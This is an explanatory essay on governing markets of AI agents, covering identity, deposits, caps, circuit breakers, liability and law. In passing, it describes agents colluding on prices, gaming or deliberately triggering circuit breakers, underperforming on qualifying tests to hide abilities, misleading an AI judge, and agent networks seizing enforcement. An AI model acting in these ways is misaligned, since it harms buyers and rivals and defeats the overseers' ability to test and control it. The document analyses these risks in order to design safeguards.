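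Every agent in this market would have a cryptographic identifier that nobody can forge. A central directory would link the identifiers of each agent and any agents it created to the owner's verified legal identity. A log would store each action with a short code computed from the previous entry, so if someone altered an old entry, the codes after it would no longer match.

A market's operator could enforce registration by turning unregistered agents away. In open settings nobody can do this, and people who run agents on their own computers have no obvious body to register them with. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. They compare the lack of a registration body to the gap that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically,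 but agents have no equivalent service.

An owner could evade the directory by paying other people to register agents for it. An owner can also write a false record in the log, which can only reveal whether someone changed a record later. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to warn everyone who might check it.

Registration would burden people without official papers and anyone with a reason to stay private. As a compromise, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that on sites people can visit anonymously, an agent would prove that somebody had authorised it without revealing who. An agent could similarly prove that it has enough money for a purchase without showing its balance, which would have helped the buying agents that revealed their budgets in the bargaining experiments.

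### Reputation and deposits

Once agents have lasting identities, others can look up their past behavior. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an agent that breached trust would quickly lose its credentials and have its assets frozen while overseers examined its history.

The simplest way to cheat a reputation system is to register several agents and have them praise one another. Linking agents to owners helps, because the system can then ignore praise between agents with the same owner. But it doesn't stop an agent from dealing honestly in fifty small sales and cheating in the fifty-first, when much more money is at stake.

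Deposits address this, because they can grow with the size of the deal. Suppose an agent can gain *G* by cheating, overseers catch a fraction *p* of cheats, and an agent that is caught loses both the gain and its deposit *D*. Cheating then has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pD*

so the deposit deters it when *D* is above *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If an agent could gain $1,000 and overseers catch half of all cheats, a deposit just over $1,000 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the deposit has to exceed $9,000. A large firm can tie up that sum far more easily than a household can, so poor enforcement turns deposits into a barrier for poorer owners.

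Tomašev and colleagues would have an independent AI overseer decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, and they accept that AI judges need strong protection against manipulation. An agent that could mislead the judge might even be able to take an honest rival's deposit.

Reputation can entrench agents that are already well known, because they attract more business and so collect more ratings. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise ratings. At the time of their report, they knew of no working system that both resisted fake identities and encouraged criticism.

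### Limits on what an agent can accumulate

Successful agents can buy more computing power and become more successful. If two agents start at the same size and reinvest everything, with one growing by 12% a round and the other by 10%, the first will be about 2.5 times as large as the second after 50 rounds.

Tomašev and colleagues want to keep any agent, owner or group of agents from gaining too large a share of computing resources and power. Their proposals include taxes on excessive accumulation, resource quotas that take effect automatically at a threshold, and extra inspections of those that seek power. The market's operator could enforce such limits on the resources it tracks, but would have trouble measuring influence or money held elsewhere.

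How well the limit works depends heavily on whether it applies to agents, owners or groups. If each agent is capped at 100 units, an owner can register ten agents and use 1,000. If each owner is capped, owners may set up shell companies to get around the limit. A cap on groups requires someone to work out which agents belong together, which is hard because agents can copy themselves, disappear and act through others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest mapping who interacts with whom, as researchers do for human social networks, but the existing methods would need a lot of adapting.

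Caps also burden legitimate users who have large tasks, such as a laboratory that runs millions of drug simulations. And a dominant firm could lobby for a limit just above its own holdings, which would stop rivals from overtaking it without reducing what it already holds.

A small fee for each action is a gentler limit. At a tenth of a cent each, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's queue experiment would have cost $2,400, or more than $20 for each of the 117 the system accepted. Most owners would probably have stopped long before that. Tomašev and colleagues propose such fees but accept that they have drawbacks. One is that a flat fee is harder on people with little money, and an owner who values a place at $1,000 would keep flooding the queue.

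They also suggest charging agents for damage to shared resources. An agent that adds near-duplicates to a shared database makes it slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a high fee. An agent that adds something new and verifiable would pay little. Setting these fees requires a good measure of what is new, and duplicates are sometimes useful.

### Stopping a market

Stock exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast. An agent market could have similar circuit breakers, triggered by warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking most of a resource. Tomašev and colleagues propose starting with mild measures, such as higher fees or slower access for particular agents, and going as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Trading would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

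Suppose thousands of shopping agents look for the cheapest insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly and they all switch to it at once. When that insurer raises its price in response to the demand, they all move to the next one. Reid and colleagues, who describe this case, suggest compulsory delays between a decision and the resulting trade, as well as pauses. Either measure gives sellers and regulators time to react.

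Agents can learn to stay just below a known threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them, much as auditors don't announce which accounts they will check. An agent might also learn to trigger a pause deliberately, for instance to interrupt a rival's deal. This would disrupt everybody in the middle of a transaction, including people whose agents had done nothing wrong.

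If a failure spreads across several marketplaces and identity services, no single operator can impose a pause that stops it. Reid and colleagues point out that an operator who tried might also lack legal protection for the interruption. Keeping agent markets separate from the rest of the economy would limit the damage, but *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concedes that a completely sealed market would be useless and that any opening leaves some risk that a crisis inside will spread.

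### Who pays when nobody is clearly at fault

Better records wouldn't settle who should pay for the failed server in the opening example, because they would show twenty companies doing the same thing. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and conclude that the harm can be attributed only to the participants as a group. Tomašev and colleagues see a precedent in company law, which holds a firm liable as a whole instead of dividing the blame among its employees.

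Members of a shared market could agree to something similar in advance. Suppose the failure costs $100,000 and each company owes a share proportional to its requests. Each pays $5,000, and a company that had sent half as many requests would have paid about half as much. This gives every company a reason to send fewer requests, even though none could have prevented the failure alone. The market operator could enforce the agreement against its members, but a court would need a legal basis for extending it to outsiders.

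Insurance would add pressure to make agents safer before anything went wrong. Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover the riskiest, keeping them out of any market that required insurance. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss licensed private auditors that compete to certify compliance with public safety goals. Owners may pick the most lenient auditor, so a public body would still have to check the auditors.

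An owner can escape liability by putting its agent into a company with no assets, or by operating from a country that doesn't cooperate. Premiums and audits would burden small developers most. But without such rules, careful developers are already at a disadvantage, because safety checks make their agents slower and more expensive than their competitors'.

### Helping the owners of weaker agents

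Caps and deposits do little for people whose agents keep getting slightly worse terms, as weaker agents did in the bargaining experiments. A guaranteed minimum could help them, and a government could deliver it by providing agents itself or by subsidising private ones. Sharp and colleagues do not choose between these options, but they warn that a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition, and that governments have a mixed record with digital services.

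A public agency would have to set the minimum quality and test for it, at taxpayers' expense. Companies that supplied the agents would have a reason to lobby for a standard their existing products already met. They would also have a reason to steer users towards their own services. A state-run agent would have a different conflict of interest whenever a citizen wanted it to challenge a decision by the state.

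*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions another idea, which is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Marketplaces could enforce this, but a strong agent could deliberately do badly on the qualifying test. Reid and colleagues observe that testing can prove that an agent has an ability, but not that it lacks one it has reason to hide.

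Matching would also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because they would have fewer trading partners. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between $10 and $20. The lowest of nine prices averages $11, and the lowest of four averages $12. A weak agent that may approach only four of the nine sellers would therefore pay about 9% more. That is most of the one-eighth that weak buyers lost in Anthropic's Project Deal. Many purchases would become impossible, because the seller is a large company with a strong agent and no comparable seller has a weaker one.

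Disclosing agent quality is cheaper. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they were getting worse terms, so a warning would at least give them new information. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between free and premium agents on standard tests, and a consumer-protection agency could require companies to publish the results. The scores should go to the agent's own user, since a seller who saw them during a negotiation would know which buyers to push hardest.

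Developers could train their agents for the test, and a general score might not predict bargaining results, because negotiating style mattered so much between models of similar ability. The cost of testing would burden small developers most. Disclosure does little for someone who can't afford a better agent, so it can supplement a guaranteed minimum but can't replace one.

### What the law covers in late 2026

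Contract law deals with agents that have different owners more directly than most newer laws do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The purchasing agent's order could therefore bind its owner despite the corrected limit. The Act lets a person undo certain mistakes made while dealing with another party's electronic agent. It has no matching rule for mistakes between two agents, so the ordinary law of mistake applies to those.

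Agency law, the rules on acting for someone else (the principal), requires agents to be loyal, careful and obedient, and limits what they can do in the principal's name. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes it as a mature framework for delegated action. But agency law mainly covers the agent's relationship with its principal and the deals it makes on the principal's behalf, so it offers little help when twenty unconnected agents overload a server.

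Competition law comes closest to addressing harm that agents cause together, because a cartel needs at least two members. American and European law forbid competitors to agree on prices, and using software to carry out the agreement is no defence. But neither generally forbids sellers to watch one another's prices and match them independently. In Anthropic's market experiment, the sellers that agreed on minimum prices in a private channel did what the law forbids people to do. Those that later matched prices by watching a public list may have done nothing illegal, even if buyers paid just as much.

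California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt its prices. The law would still be hard to apply to independent agents that learn to keep prices high without conspiracy or coercion.

Recent AI laws mostly regulate developers and users one system at a time. The EU AI Act puts duties on suppliers and users of AI systems, and also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. It has no separate rules for harm between agents with different owners. But the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists tendencies to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems among the sources of risk to consider.

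California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A network of agents might do that much harm, but most cartels and overloaded servers would do far less. The duties also apply to the model's developer, who may have no connection with the agents' owners. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but takes effect on 1 January 2027.

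When *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* appeared in July 2026, Congress had only recently begun to mention AI agents, and the paper reported no known recognition of them in state legislatures. Whether a platform may exclude agents therefore depends on older laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, forbids unauthorised access to computers. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose agents shop for users, a preliminary injunction suggested that agents need permission from the platform as well as the user, though in March 2026 a court temporarily allowed the agents to operate on Amazon. Companies also have no general duty to help competitors, so a platform has a strong legal position if it wants to exclude another company's agents.

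Existing law handles unequal deals badly for a different reason. Sharp and colleagues point out that the disadvantage can build up through many small differences instead of one clear wrong. Someone who pays an eighth more in every deal may lose a lot of money over a year without any single deal being worth a lawsuit.

### Who controls the rule-maker

Capping or pausing a market requires authority over everyone in it. But an operator that can revoke identities, seize deposits and halt trade has great power to act against any agent and its owner. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their market needs some central enforcement, but warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could take control of it and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

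Private platforms already have some of this power. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that they use it to block or slow down users' agents, often secretly, and proposes three principles to restrain them. First, people allowed to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Second, platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves. Third, any restriction should address a concrete risk, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm.

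This test allows platforms to block agents in many cases. They can legitimately set limits to reduce heavy load or to protect a space meant for people. The paper reports that, according to platforms, an agent answering one query can cause twenty times as much traffic as a person. In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers banned an agent that had begun writing articles, and the paper considers the ban compatible with its principles. Protecting a platform's own shopping agent from competition would not be a legitimate reason to block others.

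The two proposals place the burden of proof on different parties. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, an agent has to prove that it is safe before it can enter, and monitored gateways control its access to the outside world. Under the principles for the agentic web, the platform has to justify keeping a user's agent out. Requiring proof of safety protects better against unfamiliar dangers, but it gives a dominant platform a strong pretext for excluding rivals. Requiring platforms to justify exclusion could let in agents that pose unfamiliar dangers, although the principles would allow platforms to cite safety tests as well as past incidents.

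A platform can't be trusted to judge its own reasons, so someone else has to apply the test. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* first considers the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which might treat secret blocking as deception. But appeals courts have recently struck down major FTC rules, and the agency probably couldn't create a general right of access, which would take new legislation.

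Secret circuit-breaker triggers raise a similar problem. If only the operator knows the triggers, it can claim that almost any pause was justified, so its power wouldn't count as controlled even on the procedural view of domination. One solution is to publish what counts as a violation and show the detection methods only to outside reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene. Others have designed a separation of powers for groups of agents, and this proposal extends it to a whole market.

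Dividing authority makes fast-spreading failures harder to stop. Reid and colleagues describe open settings in which many bodies could help contain a cascade but none can stop it on its own. They argue that shared identity systems and emergency brakes will be much easier to build now than after large populations of agents depend on alternatives.

Decisions that have to be made faster could be more centralised. A pause may have to start within seconds, so one operator needs the authority to order it, but the pause could end after an hour unless a separate body renews it. Permanently revoking an identity or taking a deposit can usually wait for an appeal, with a temporary freeze in the meantime. An operator could then shut out a rival for an hour, but would have to convince a body it doesn't control to extend the pause.
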